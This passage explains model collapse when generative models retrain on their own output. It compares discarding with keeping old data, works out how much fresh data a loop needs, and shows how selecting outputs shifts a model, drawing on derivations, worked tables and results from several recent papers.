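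The GPT-2 run is the better evidence that entropy can fall while perplexity improves. But falling entropy alone doesn't prove that a model is collapsing, because a model also becomes more certain as it learns to predict text better. A model may be collapsing if it becomes more certain than its accuracy justifies, and checking that requires some real text.

### Must a closed loop degenerate?

In January 2026, Zenil claimed to prove a much more general result in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*. As the share of outside data in training falls towards zero, he argued, a model inevitably degenerates: finite samples reduce its diversity, and its picture of the truth drifts at random because nothing outside corrects it. From this he argued that language models can't improve themselves without limit by training on their own output.

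The proof assumes a developer who trains each model only to reproduce its data, draws finite samples, and adds outside information only as a share of the training examples. Both effects occur under these conditions, as the examples of the vanishing words and the refitted Gaussian show. But they don't always lead to degeneration, even in this simple setting, and the later version of the paper by Zenil and colleagues withdraws the claim that the outside share must stay above some minimum.

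Whether the model's original error disappears depends on the sum of the outside data's shares over all rounds. Suppose outside data makes up 1/2 of the mix in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. Although the share falls to zero, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds, and in the long run all of it disappears. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains forever, because the shares add up to a finite amount.

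These figures ignore sampling noise. Zenil and colleagues show that the noise also dies out if samples grow fast enough that the number of outside examples per round increases without limit. Growing samples can prevent total collapse even without outside data. By their formula for the loss of variety, a pure loop with sample sizes of 4, 9, 16 and so on permanently keeps an average of half its original variety.

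The January claim also leaves the speed of collapse largely unspecified. A loop that is certain to collapse eventually may change very little over the few dozen generations a developer is likely to run. The drift also doesn't always continue. In the Gaussian loop, it stops once the variance reaches zero.

Outside information can reach a loop without appearing as training examples. A chess program can generate all its own games and still improve, because the rules determine who won. Similarly, a proof checker can reject invalid proofs, and a timing test can show whether a program runs faster. Such loops keep only outputs that pass an independent test, so the next model no longer imitates everything its predecessor wrote. A developer may also keep older data instead of replacing it each round.

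Zenil and colleagues now defend a narrower claim, which follows from their proof, that training a model to match its own output gives it no direction in which to improve. They argue that wide-ranging self-improvement is harder than chess because the system would also have to improve the tests it uses to judge itself. If those tests come from the same model, a rising score may only mean that the model's outputs match its own judgments more closely.

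## Does keeping the old data prevent collapse?

A developer who keeps the original data and adds each model's output to it avoids much of this damage. In this accumulate regime, the first model trains on real data, the second on the real data plus the first model's output, and so on. The developer adds no new real data after the start, so if each round adds as many examples as the original dataset contains, real data makes up a tenth of the training set in round 10 and a hundredth in round 100.

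Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that the web is more like a dataset that keeps its old data than one that replaces it, because new pages don't delete old ones. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. They still regard this setting as pessimistic because it assumes nobody filters the generated text. Their main result is that when old data is kept, the error of a repeatedly retrained model can stay below a fixed limit even as the share of real data falls towards zero.

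### Where the limit of 1.645 comes from

They prove this for linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features plus random noise. The first model estimates the weights from T real examples. In each later round, the current model predicts outcomes for the same T inputs, the developer adds as much random noise as the real data contains, and the next model trains on the result. The argument is easiest to follow when the model is a single number that estimates an average.

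1. Let the true average be θ\*. The T real examples average θ\* + e₁, where e₁ is the sampling error, so the first model is θ₁ = θ\* + e₁.
2. The first model generates T new examples, which average θ₁ + e₂. The new error e₂ is independent of e₁ and typically just as large.
3. Under replacement, the second model is θ₁ + e₂, the third is θ₂ + e₃, and the n-th is θ\* + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. If each error has variance v, the expected squared error of the n-th model is n·v.
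4. Under accumulation, the second model averages both batches. One batch averages θ₁ and the other θ₁ + e₂, so θ₂ = θ₁ + e₂/2. The third batch averages θ₂ + e₃ and makes up a third of the pool, so θ₃ = θ₂ + e₃/3. The n-th model is θ\* + e₁ + e₂/2 + … + eₙ/n.
5. Squaring turns the factor 1/i into 1/i². The expected squared error is v·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds v·π²/6, or about 1.645·v.

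Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same formula for regression with d uncorrelated features. The first model's error is σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise and T is the number of examples per round. With ten features, a noise variance of 1 and 111 examples per round, the first error is 0.1. By round 10 it is 1.0 under replacement and 0.155 under accumulation.

Accumulation also gives later models more training data, which could explain the difference by itself. One can separate the two effects by having the latest model generate a completely new dataset each round, as large as the accumulated pool would be. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

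| Round | Replace | Replace, with as much data as the pool | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| long run | no limit | no limit | 1.645 |

Training on a larger dataset each round reduces the error added in round i from v to v/i, but the total error still grows without limit because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. Keeping the old data reduces the error added in round i further, to v/i², so the total stays finite.

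The limit hardly depends on how much data each round adds. For the simple average, the total error stays below twice the error of the first estimate, even if every batch is larger than all the earlier data combined. This is because a larger batch has more weight in the pool but also a more precise average.

Accumulation limits new errors but doesn't correct old ones. The first model's error e₁ stays in every later model at full size and accounts for 1 of the 1.645. With unlimited data, each model would match the pool exactly and generate more data like it, so every model is still a neutral fixed point. The loop settles near its first model, even if that model is inaccurate.

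### Beyond regression

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, prove that the same factor applies to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression. With enough data, the fitted parameters of such a model are approximately the true ones plus an average of small contributions, one from each example, so fitting behaves like the averaging in the steps above. The generated examples come from slightly wrong models, but a theorem by Lucien Le Cam lets us analyse the pool as if it were all real and then correct for the difference.

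When each round keeps the old data, the model is always at least as accurate as one trained on 60% of the original real data. If new data replaces the old instead, the model in round 10 is only as accurate as one trained on 10% of the real data.

The proof assumes that the real data follows a model of the chosen type, that models generate only the outcomes, and that the inputs come from a known, fixed distribution. The last layer of a language model is a logistic regression, but training also changes the layers below it, which supply its inputs.

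Dey and Donoho refitted logistic regressions for 50 rounds on four small datasets about diabetes, heart disease, breast cancer and Titanic passengers. Under accumulation, the loss barely rose. When they trained classifiers on image features from pretrained networks, the loss rose under both regimes, though more slowly under accumulation. They stopped that training early to save computation, so the fits weren't exact.

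Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, a paper that appeared at the ICML conference in 2025, work out what accumulation does to the refitted Gaussian. With n samples per round, its expected variance settles at

σ² · sin(π/√n) / (π/√n).

If the old data is kept and each round adds n = 100 samples, the expected variance levels off at 98.4% of the original. The mean's expected squared drift is 1.6% of σ², about π²/6 times the first model's error of σ²/n. When each round's data instead replaced the old data, the median loop had kept only 0.00004 of the original variance after 1,000 rounds.

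The same factor applies to the tea-and-coffee loop. With ten draws per round, accumulating the data preserves an average of 84% of the original variety indefinitely, while replacing it each round leaves an average of 35% after ten rounds.

### Errors in the same direction

The sum of 1/i² applies only if the errors are random and independent. A systematic error, such as the leftover noise in diffusion models, has the same direction every time. If each model deviates from its training data by the same amount δ, the tenth model is 10δ from the truth under replacement and δ·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or 2.9δ, under accumulation. The accumulation distance reaches 7.5δ in round 1,000 and grows without limit.

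Sampling temperature has a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.9, replacement raises the share of "tea" from 70% to 92% in ten rounds. Accumulation also ends with almost nothing but "tea", but it takes tens of thousands of rounds to reach 92%, because each new batch is added to an ever larger pool.

Kazdan and colleagues found a case of this kind in kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves together. Each generated point is an old one shifted at random, so the generated data is always slightly more spread out than the training data. They report that in the simplest version the loss on real data may grow without limit even under accumulation, although very slowly. The loss stays bounded if the developer chooses the width of the curves carefully. In some of their tests the loss fell over the rounds, because the generated points filled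 gaps between the real ones.

Systematic error may also explain a result that seems to contradict the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention image experiments by Martínez and others in which models deteriorated quickly despite accumulation. This seemed to happen only when each round added twice as much generated data as the pool already contained. Random errors would do little harm at that rate, but the newest batch makes up two thirds of the training set, so two thirds of any systematic error passes into the pool each round. This is close to replacing the old data entirely.

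### Experiments with text, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation on three kinds of generative model. The language models had between 9 and 125 million parameters and trained on TinyStories, which contains 470 million tokens. In each round, the latest model generated a dataset of the same size. They then trained a new model from scratch, either on that dataset alone or on all the data so far. The table shows the cross-entropy loss on held-out original stories, where lower is better.

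| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace | Round 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

Replacing the old data made every model worse, and a low temperature made the decline far steeper. The decline was smaller but still clear when the first GPT-2 model trained on a fully generated dataset as large as the pool (2.18 in round 4).

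The models improved slightly under accumulation, but they probably didn't learn anything new from the generated stories. A model that reads four times as much text once also takes about four times as many training steps, and a small model may have needed more training. The experiment didn't include a model trained equally long on the original stories alone. The original stories, from TinyStories, were also written by models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

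The team trained a diffusion model on 40,000 three-dimensional structures of drug-like molecules and ran eight rounds. Under replacement, the loss jumped in the first round that used generated data and then changed little. Under accumulation, it stayed roughly constant.

The image experiment is less favourable. A variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them, was trained on photographs of celebrities' faces and generated 163,000 new faces after each round. Under replacement, the models eventually produced essentially one face. Under accumulation, the loss still rose from round to round, though much more slowly. The generated faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared. The model could still accurately reconstruct glasses and hats from real photographs, so testing reconstruction alone would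 not reveal that it rarely generated them.

Kazdan and colleagues used larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned them for ten rounds on about 12,500 instruction-following examples plus the models' own outputs. The loss on real data rose under replacement and stayed stable under accumulation. This study is the best evidence here about language models of a useful size, but it covered only fine-tuning on one dataset and measured only average loss.

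### A growing pool and a fixed budget

Full accumulation needs more computing power every round, because the model in round 100 trains on 100 times as much data as the first. Kazdan and colleagues therefore study a workflow between the other two, in which the developer keeps all the data but trains each new model on a random sample of it of fixed size.

They compared the three workflows on Gaussians, kernel density estimation, linear regression, instruction fine-tuning and language models trained on TinyStories. In all five, the fixed budget gave a higher loss than full accumulation and a lower loss than replacement. The paper's abstract describes the degradation under the fixed budget as "slow and gradual rather than explosive", and in most cases the loss levelled off.

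It is unclear whether the error always levels off. Dey and Donoho simulated a million runs in which each model estimates the centre of a bell curve by taking the median of its data. After 100 rounds, they couldn't tell whether the error had levelled off or was still growing slowly.

For the simple average, one can calculate the answer. Each round now has two sampling errors, one from selecting data from the pool and one from generating the new batch. In round i, both enter the pool with a weight of 1/i, so their squares again add up to a finite total. The current model also has its own selection error, which doesn't shrink over the rounds but doesn't build up either. Expressed as a multiple of the first model's error, the expected squared error is 1.75 in round 2 and 2.65 in round 10, and it levels off at π²/2 − 2, or about 2.93. A fixed budget therefore less than doubles the expected squared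 error compared with full accumulation. The calculation covers only random errors, so it doesn't settle the question for language models.

The fixed budget also preserves rare content better than replacement does. A word missing from one round's selection stays in the pool, so a later selection can include it again.

### When accumulation still fails

Dey and Donoho fix the number of rounds and let the amount of data grow without limit, so their result doesn't cover what happens with a given dataset as the share of real data approaches zero. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) address this case for maximum likelihood in *When Models Don't Collapse*. They prove that if three conditions hold near the true model, the error stays about as small as the first model's error, however many rounds follow. The number of examples per round only has to grow about as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number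 of rounds.

1. All models in the family can produce the same set of outcomes, even if with very different probabilities.
2. The log-probability of each example changes smoothly as the parameters change, with no jumps or sudden bends.
3. Every possible change in the parameters changes the model's distribution noticeably, so the data can reveal it.

Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately. A language model meets the first, because it gives every token some probability. The third is doubtful, because in many networks you can double the weights going into a hidden unit and halve the weights coming out without changing any prediction, so some parameter changes don't affect the data the model generates.

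They also show that accumulation can fail badly without such conditions, even in families where maximum likelihood on real data works well. In their first example, the real data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each model in the family is a mixture, and a parameter α sets how much of its output falls between 2 and 3, where there is no real data. Part of that output forms a spike, which can be anywhere between 2 and 3 and becomes extremely narrow as α increases.

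1. The first model trains on n real examples. To fit the largest of them slightly better, maximum likelihood sets α to about 1/(2n) instead of 0. This is a tiny error, and the first model is excellent.
2. The first model then generates n examples. In about one case out of five, at least one of them lands between 2 and 3.
3. The second model trains on the real and the generated data together. By choosing a large α and placing the spike on the stray point, it gives that point an enormous probability density. This gain outweighs the slightly worse fit to all the other examples, including the real ones.
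4. The second model now produces a substantial share of its output where no real data exists, and a larger n doesn't make this less likely.

In this example, the family of models depends on the sample size n. A second construction gives a single family that collapses for every sample size, after a number of rounds that can be made to grow arbitrarily slowly with n.

Both examples are artificial and need a model family in which a tiny change in the parameters can change the distribution enormously. Barzilai and Shamir doubt that one could build a counterexample without this feature. The danger is probably greater for images or molecules than for text. The density of a continuous quantity has no upper limit, whereas a language model can't give a token a probability above 1, which limits how much it can gain by fitting one stray example.

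### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Researchers who disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse often agree about the measurements. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions of model collapse. The table applies each definition to the results above. "Loss" means the average loss on real data.

| Definition of collapse | What happens under accumulation |
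|---|---|
| 1. The loss rises catastrophically | Not in the experiments, but it can in Barzilai and Shamir's examples |
| 2. The loss rises at all | Yes in regression and for the face generator, no for the small language models |
| 3. The loss grows without limit | No in regression, very slowly in the simplest kernel density estimation |
| 4. Variety shrinks towards zero | No for the Gaussian |
| 5. The scaling law changes, so extra data helps less than it should | In regression, extra real data helps as usual, but extra generated data doesn't |
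| 6. Distinct kinds of data vanish or blend together | The generated faces kept their main kinds of variation |
| 7. Rare data vanishes | Yes in part, since glasses and accessories largely disappeared from the generated faces |
| 8. Models produce things that real data never contains | Yes in Barzilai and Shamir's examples |

Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face generator on a fixed set of real photographs plus the accumulated outputs of earlier models. A standard measure of the difference between real and generated images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They concluded that keeping the real data "only delays the inevitable degradation". Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that accumulation avoids collapse. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, the first team counted any increase in loss as collapse (definition 2), while the second counted only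 unlimited growth (definition 3).

A single paper can also use "collapse" in more than one sense. Shumailov and colleagues define early and late collapse (definitions 7 and 6), but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the language-model experiment in that paper shows neither, partly because perplexity levelled off after its initial rise. The experiment does fit definition 8, because later models wrote things that the first model would never have produced.

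The same problem affects the refitted Gaussian under replacement. Its average distance from the original grows without limit, which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to its drifting mean rather than its vanishing variance. Even this explanation holds only for the average over many loops, because in a typical loop the mean stops moving as the curve narrows.

"Collapse" still has no settled meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines model collapse as the disappearance of the original data's diversity, which can happen even when the average loss is stable.

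Some results differ in substance because they concern different situations. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. That proof considers one round of training with a fixed share of data from a flawed model, rather than a loop.

Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that the loss of future models won't diverge or rise catastrophically as long as datasets keep growing and improving. They expect models to lose some rare data, but they don't know how much or how fast. To their knowledge, nobody had yet connected the definitions of collapse that don't rely on average loss to whether data accumulates or is replaced. Two of them also co-wrote both of the experimental papers led by Gerstgrasser and Kazdan.

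## How much fresh data does the loop need?

Keeping old data limits the noise that builds up over the rounds, as the π²/6 result showed, but it adds no new information about the world, so it can't correct the first model's errors the way fresh data can. How much fresh data a loop needs depends mostly on what the developer does with the old data and what kind of errors the models make.

### Fresh data in every round

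Suppose that people continue a certain phrase with "tea" 70% of the time, but the first model has learned 50%. Each round, the developer trains only on new data, of which a share λ comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text. With λ = 0.9, "tea" makes up 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 50% = 52% of the continuations in the next training set. At the population level, the next model learns exactly that. If p\* is the human frequency and p(t) the model's, then

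p(t+1) = (1 − λ)·p\* + λ·p(t),

and subtracting p\* from both sides leaves

p(t+1) − p\* = λ·(p(t) − p\*).

Each round multiplies the gap by λ. Hardt derives this for all next-word probabilities at once. This is the same process as the watch-time loop, with λ as the feedback strength *b*. Its fixed point is p\* for any λ below 1, so the synthetic share affects only how long the correction takes. At λ = 0.9, about 12% of the gap remains after 20 rounds, which puts "tea" at 67.6%. At λ = 0.99, 82% remains.

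If the synthetic share λ changes from round to round, the fraction of the gap that remains is the product of all the λs. For a small fresh share f, 1 − f is close to e^(−f), so the remaining fraction is roughly e^(−S), where S is the sum of the fresh shares. Reducing the gap to 1% of its original size requires S to be about 4.6. The gap closes completely only if S grows without limit or if some round uses only fresh data.

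A share of fresh data that falls as 1/t is therefore enough, but one that falls as 1/t² is not, as in the examples from Zenil and colleagues.

Hardt's calculation applies to each context separately, so every relevant context has to keep appearing in the fresh data. If a tenth of the corpus is fresh but none of the fresh text discusses a rare disease, λ is 1 for questions about that disease. The model's errors on those questions remain unless the network carries over something it learned from other contexts.

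*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) proves that a loop whose "real" data comes from a biased source converges to the biased distribution. Models may also influence the source, since chatbots may change how people write, as Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) point out in *From Collapse to Improvement*. If a fifth of the supposedly fresh text imitates the latest model, a fresh share of 10% works like one of 8%.

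### Fresh data added to a growing pool

Now suppose the developer keeps the old data. The first model trains on one batch, and every later round adds a batch of the same size. A share f of each new batch is fresh, and the latest model generates the rest.

As in the accumulate regime, the model's own output leaves the frequencies in the pool unchanged, so only the fresh examples change them. After the first addition, the pool holds two batches and the new fresh examples make up f/2 of it, which multiplies the gap by 1 − f/2. The next two additions multiply it by 1 − f/3 and 1 − f/4. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds t, so the product of these factors falls roughly as t^(−f). Hardt's general result has the same exponent, the fresh share of what each round adds.

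The table shows how much of the first model's gap remains.

| Fresh share of new data | Old data | After 5 rounds | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | discarded | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | kept | 86% | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| 50% | discarded | 3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | kept | 45% | 24% | 11% | 4% |

When 10% of the data is fresh, halving the gap takes about 1,000 (2^10) times as many rounds, so although the loop converges in theory, no developer will retrain that many times.

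Because the pool keeps growing, a constant stream of fresh data becomes an ever smaller part of it. The gap closes only if the ratio of fresh examples to pool size, summed over all rounds, is infinite. This explains a result from Bakshi and Chakraborty's simulation of a model that learns the frequencies of 50 words. They let the fresh share fall as 1/t while the batches grew as t² or t³. By their theory, a model trained only on the newest batch recovers the true frequencies in this case, but the simulated models trained on all batches didn't. With batches of size t², round t adds about t fresh examples to a pool of about t³/3, and the ratio, 3/t², has a finite sum.

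### Noise and old errors

These calculations assume unlimited data. For finite batches, Bakshi and Chakraborty derive the exact error of a model that learns word frequencies. Let R(t) be the expected squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones in round t. If all batches have the same large size, their formula is approximately

R(t) = R(0) + λ²·R(t−1).

This is the earlier formula for inherited sampling error with λ in place of *b*, so the error levels off at R(0)/(1 − λ²). At λ = 0.9, that is 5.3 times the first model's error. If the batch size is fixed, later models are never better than the first, no matter how high the share of fresh data is.

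The next table compares four ways of using the same data for the simple average from the accumulation example. Each round after the first brings in one batch, and any fresh data makes up 10% of it. The middle column gives the expected squared error from sampling in round 100, as a multiple of the first model's. The last column covers the case where the first dataset was also biased, for instance because it came from an unrepresentative website.

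| Training data | Sampling error | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| Newest batch, 10% fresh | 5.3 | under 0.01% |
| All batches, nothing fresh | 1.63 | 100% |
| All batches, 10% fresh | 0.78 | 66% |
| Only the real data from all batches | 0.09 | 9% |

Retaining old data averages out the noise but preserves the first model's errors. Discarding it removes those errors quickly but leaves much more noise. The last row does better than the third on both counts, so in this simple model a developer who can tell real data from generated data should leave the generated data out, though in practice developers often can't tell them apart.

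An imperfect detector helps with bias more than with noise. Suppose 10% of a batch is fresh, and the detector wrongly discards 5% of the human text and lets through 20% of the machine text. By a formula in Bakshi and Chakraborty, the fresh share rises to 35%, and only 27% of the batch remains. If the developer trains on the newest batch, each round multiplies the gap by 0.65 instead of 0.9. But the smaller batch raises the long-run sampling error from 5.3 to about 6.4 times the first model's, unless the developer collects more data. Detection also gets harder as the model improves, because its text becomes more like human text.

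Growing batches can remove the noise entirely, as Zenil and colleagues also found. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that the batches can grow arbitrarily slowly, as long as they grow without limit and the fresh share stays above some minimum.

Without fresh data, generated data can't contain more information about the world than the data behind it. Suppose that a second dataset depends on the world only through the first, as generated data does, and that the loss is convex. Then a theorem guarantees that for any method of learning from the second dataset, there is a method that uses only the first and does at least as well. It averages the models that the original method would produce from all the second datasets that the first could have led to. Because the loss is convex, the averaged model's loss is no higher than the average loss of those models. Generated data may still help a particular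 training method extract the information in the first dataset. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows how the data was generated, so it doesn't cover data that someone with outside knowledge has selected.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also retrained a small GPT-2 model on film plots. Perplexity rose sharply when the model trained only on generated plots. They describe the mixed settings inconsistently, giving the fresh share in one as both three quarters and one quarter, and reporting another as both improving and not improving. The evidence that fresh data improves the models therefore comes from the proofs and the simpler simulations.

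### Models that make the same mistake every time

Fresh data can't fully correct an error that every new model makes again. If each model again deviates from its training data by the same amount δ, the gap follows

gap(t+1) = λ·gap(t) + δ,

and settles at δ/(1 − λ). With 10% fresh data, the loop ends up 10δ away from the truth.

At some sampling temperatures, the loop's starting point can also matter. Suppose again that people write "tea" 70% of the time, and the developer trains on the newest data and generates the synthetic part at a temperature of 0.9.

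| Fresh share | Long-run share of "tea" |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 4% | 96%, or 15% if the first model is below 37% |
| 0% | 100%, or 0% if the first model is below 50% |

Above a fresh share of about 4.7%, every loop converges to the same fixed point, although that point is higher than the human frequency. Below that share, there are two attracting fixed points, and a loop whose first model outputs "tea" 30% of the time moves away from the human frequency, even though every round includes some human text. The threshold is lower when the temperature is closer to 1.

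Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, study a different imperfection, a family of models that can't represent the data exactly. Each round trains on the same real dataset plus ρ generated examples for every real one. Their λ is this ratio, not a share, and the synthetic share is ρ/(1 + ρ). They prove that a loop that starts close enough to the best model in the family converges to it if

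ρ·(1 + k) < 1/2.

k is 0 if the model family contains the real data distribution, and it increases with the distance between the real data and the best model in the family. At k = 0, the ratio of synthetic to real data must be below 1/2, so less than one third of the training data can be synthetic. The proof also requires k to be below 1, and as k approaches 1, the limit on the synthetic share falls to one fifth.

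A loop with a synthetic share above one third may still be stable. Hardt's calculation gives convergence at any share below 100% for a model family that contains the real distribution, so the one-third limit comes from the method of proof. Bertrand and colleagues say their condition is sufficient and may not be necessary.

They tested this on diffusion models, which they fine-tuned repeatedly on a mix of photographs and generated images. Models that trained only on their own images deteriorated. On CIFAR-10, the EDM model remained stable at every mix they tried, up to equal amounts of real and generated images. On a dataset of faces, it was stable only when the ratio of generated to real images was below 0.5. That matches the theoretical limit, but probably by coincidence, since the same model remained stable above the limit on CIFAR-10.

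Contrary to Alemohammad and colleagues, Bertrand and colleagues conclude that a loop can be stable without fresh data if every round of training includes the original photographs. Reusing them can keep later models close to the best model that those photographs support, but correcting flaws in the photographs requires new ones.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, also mix a fixed real dataset into every round. If d is the most that a new model can deviate from its training data, their bound on the drift after i rounds contains the term

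d·(1 − λ^i)/(1 − λ),

which is what the recursion for δ gives for a loop that starts without a gap. It stays finite for any constant share of real data and grows in proportion to i as that share approaches zero.

Fu and colleagues' second condition is recursive stability, which measures how much a model's output after i rounds changes if one example in the original dataset changes. A loop with poor recursive stability can amplify a single odd example. They show that transformers, the networks behind language models, satisfy the condition if a constant share of the data is real.

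That constant can be close to 100%. For a network with L layers, the synthetic share must be below about B^(−L), where B depends on a limit on the size of the attention weights. With six layers and a limit of 0.1, the data must be about 90% real. With a limit of 1, only about one example in 120 million may be synthetic. This is a worst-case bound, so real transformers may tolerate far more synthetic data. The proof also covers in-context learning, in which a transformer learns from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, but that part has little bearing on retraining.

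### Strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves that a tiny share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This seems to contradict the finding that a little fresh data can correct a loop.

Dohmatob and colleagues study linear regression on a dataset in which a share λ of the examples comes from a flawed source. The source's answers differ from the true ones by c² on average, measured as a squared difference. With n examples, d parameters, noise of variance σ² and many examples per parameter, the error is approximately

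σ²·d/n + λ²·c².

Only the first term shrinks as the dataset grows. Even with unlimited data, the model learns a weighted average of the true rule and the flawed one, so it is off by λ times the difference between them. For example, when d = 100, σ² = 1, c² = 1 and λ = 0.1, increasing the dataset from ten thousand to a million examples roughly halves the error, from 0.021 to 0.010. With real data alone, the error would fall a hundredfold.

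The two results agree for a single round. Hardt's gap shrinks by a factor of λ, so the squared gap shrinks by a factor of λ² to λ²·c², the floor in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula. Dohmatob and colleagues measure how the error of a single fit changes as n increases while the flawed source stays the same. Hardt measures how the gap changes over many rounds as each new model replaces the source. With this replacement, the floor falls to λ⁴·c² after the second round and λ⁶·c² after the third. At λ = 0.1, the floors after the three rounds are 0.01·c², 0.0001·c² and 0.000001·c².

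Which result applies depends on whether the source of bad data persists. A loop that always samples the latest model can recover from a bad start. But if a developer's crawl always contains the same proportion of text from a flawed model that never improves, there is a permanent floor on the error. The same is true if the developer's own models repeat a systematic error, as in the temperature example.

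Dohmatob and colleagues confirmed the floor with two-layer networks on images of handwritten digits, where the error stopped falling as the dataset grew unless the synthetic share was close to zero. The evidence for language models is weaker. When the same researchers trained GPT-2 models on children's stories mixed with stories from another GPT-2 model, a moderate share of generated stories slowed the improvement from adding data. They expect a plateau but didn't observe one.

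### Losing a rare kind of data within a few rounds

A loop that recovers in the long run can still lose rare kinds of data along the way. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, estimate how likely this is over six rounds. Each round trains a small generative model from scratch on 128 examples, of which a fixed number are fresh and the rest come from the previous model. In the main experiments, the examples are points in a plane that form a common cluster and a rare one. The researchers also add random noise to some or all of the generated points. A loop fails if, after six rounds, the model generates less than half the proper share of points in the core of the rare cluster.

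In one setting, 40 of the 128 examples were fresh and the rare cluster made up 5% of the real data. By Hardt's formula, only 11% of an initial gap would remain after six rounds. But 26% of the loops failed with moderate noise on every generated point, and 52% failed with stronger noise on a quarter of the points, at the same average variance.

Part of the reason is that the samples are small. Forty fresh examples have a 13% chance of including no members of the rare cluster. Even a dataset of 128 real examples, which should contain about six members, has an 11% chance of containing three or fewer, so some of these failures would happen without any loop. A larger dataset would protect a cluster that makes up 5% of the data, but a kind of document that appears six times among a billion would be about as vulnerable as this cluster was, unless the model can reconstruct it from related documents.

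Counting rare examples doesn't always reveal the loss. The researchers ran a similar loop on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and accessories, with bags as the rare kind. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The noise made typical bags less typical and caused the classifier to label images of other items as bags.

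Running hundreds of complete loops for every mix of fresh and generated data would take a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues train many models for a single round instead. They start from datasets with different numbers of rare examples and measure how each model's output depends on that number. They then calculate the risk over six rounds from the probabilities of drawing each number of rare examples. For nine of the ten kinds of model they tested on the points in the plane, the predicted risk was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. It was off by 16 points for standard DDIM, a sampling method for diffusion models, because that model's output kept drifting over several rounds, which single-round training didn't reveal.

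## Where does the loop end up when someone chooses which outputs are kept?

The calculations about fresh data assume that generated examples enter the training set unfiltered, but often someone filters them first. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like best. JourneyDB, a public dataset for training image models, includes only pictures that users chose to enlarge. Developers also filter generated text with reward models, automatic checks or another language model. The selector is whoever or whatever decides which outputs to keep.

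Without a selector, every model is a neutral fixed point at the population level. A selector shifts the model toward the favoured outputs, which gain share in every round.

### Two kinds of answer

Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways, A and B, and gives answer A 10% of the time. Each user sees a large number of answers and keeps one, with probability proportional to e^r, where the reward r measures how much users like the answer. If A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's, selection multiplies the odds of A by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1.65:9, so A makes up about 15% of the kept answers. At the population level, the next model learns that share exactly.

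Each round adds 0.5 to the log-odds of A. This is the linear loop with a = 0.5 and b = 1, which has no fixed point, so A keeps gaining until it makes up nearly all the answers.

The developer can slow this down by mixing in reference data, which comes from the same source every round and always contains 10% A. In the last column of the table, reference data makes up half of each training set.

| Round | Share of A, selected answers only | Share of A, half reference data |
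|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 13% |
| 3 | 33% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 18% |
| 10 | 94% | 19% |
| long run | 100% | 19% |

Selection and the reference balance when the share of A is 19%. Selection raises that share to about 28%, and averaging the result with the reference's 10% gives 19% again.

The resting point rises steeply with the synthetic share λ, from 12% A at λ = 0.2 to 39% at λ = 0.7, 78% at λ = 0.9 and 98% at λ = 0.99. Without selection, it would be 10% A for every λ below 1.

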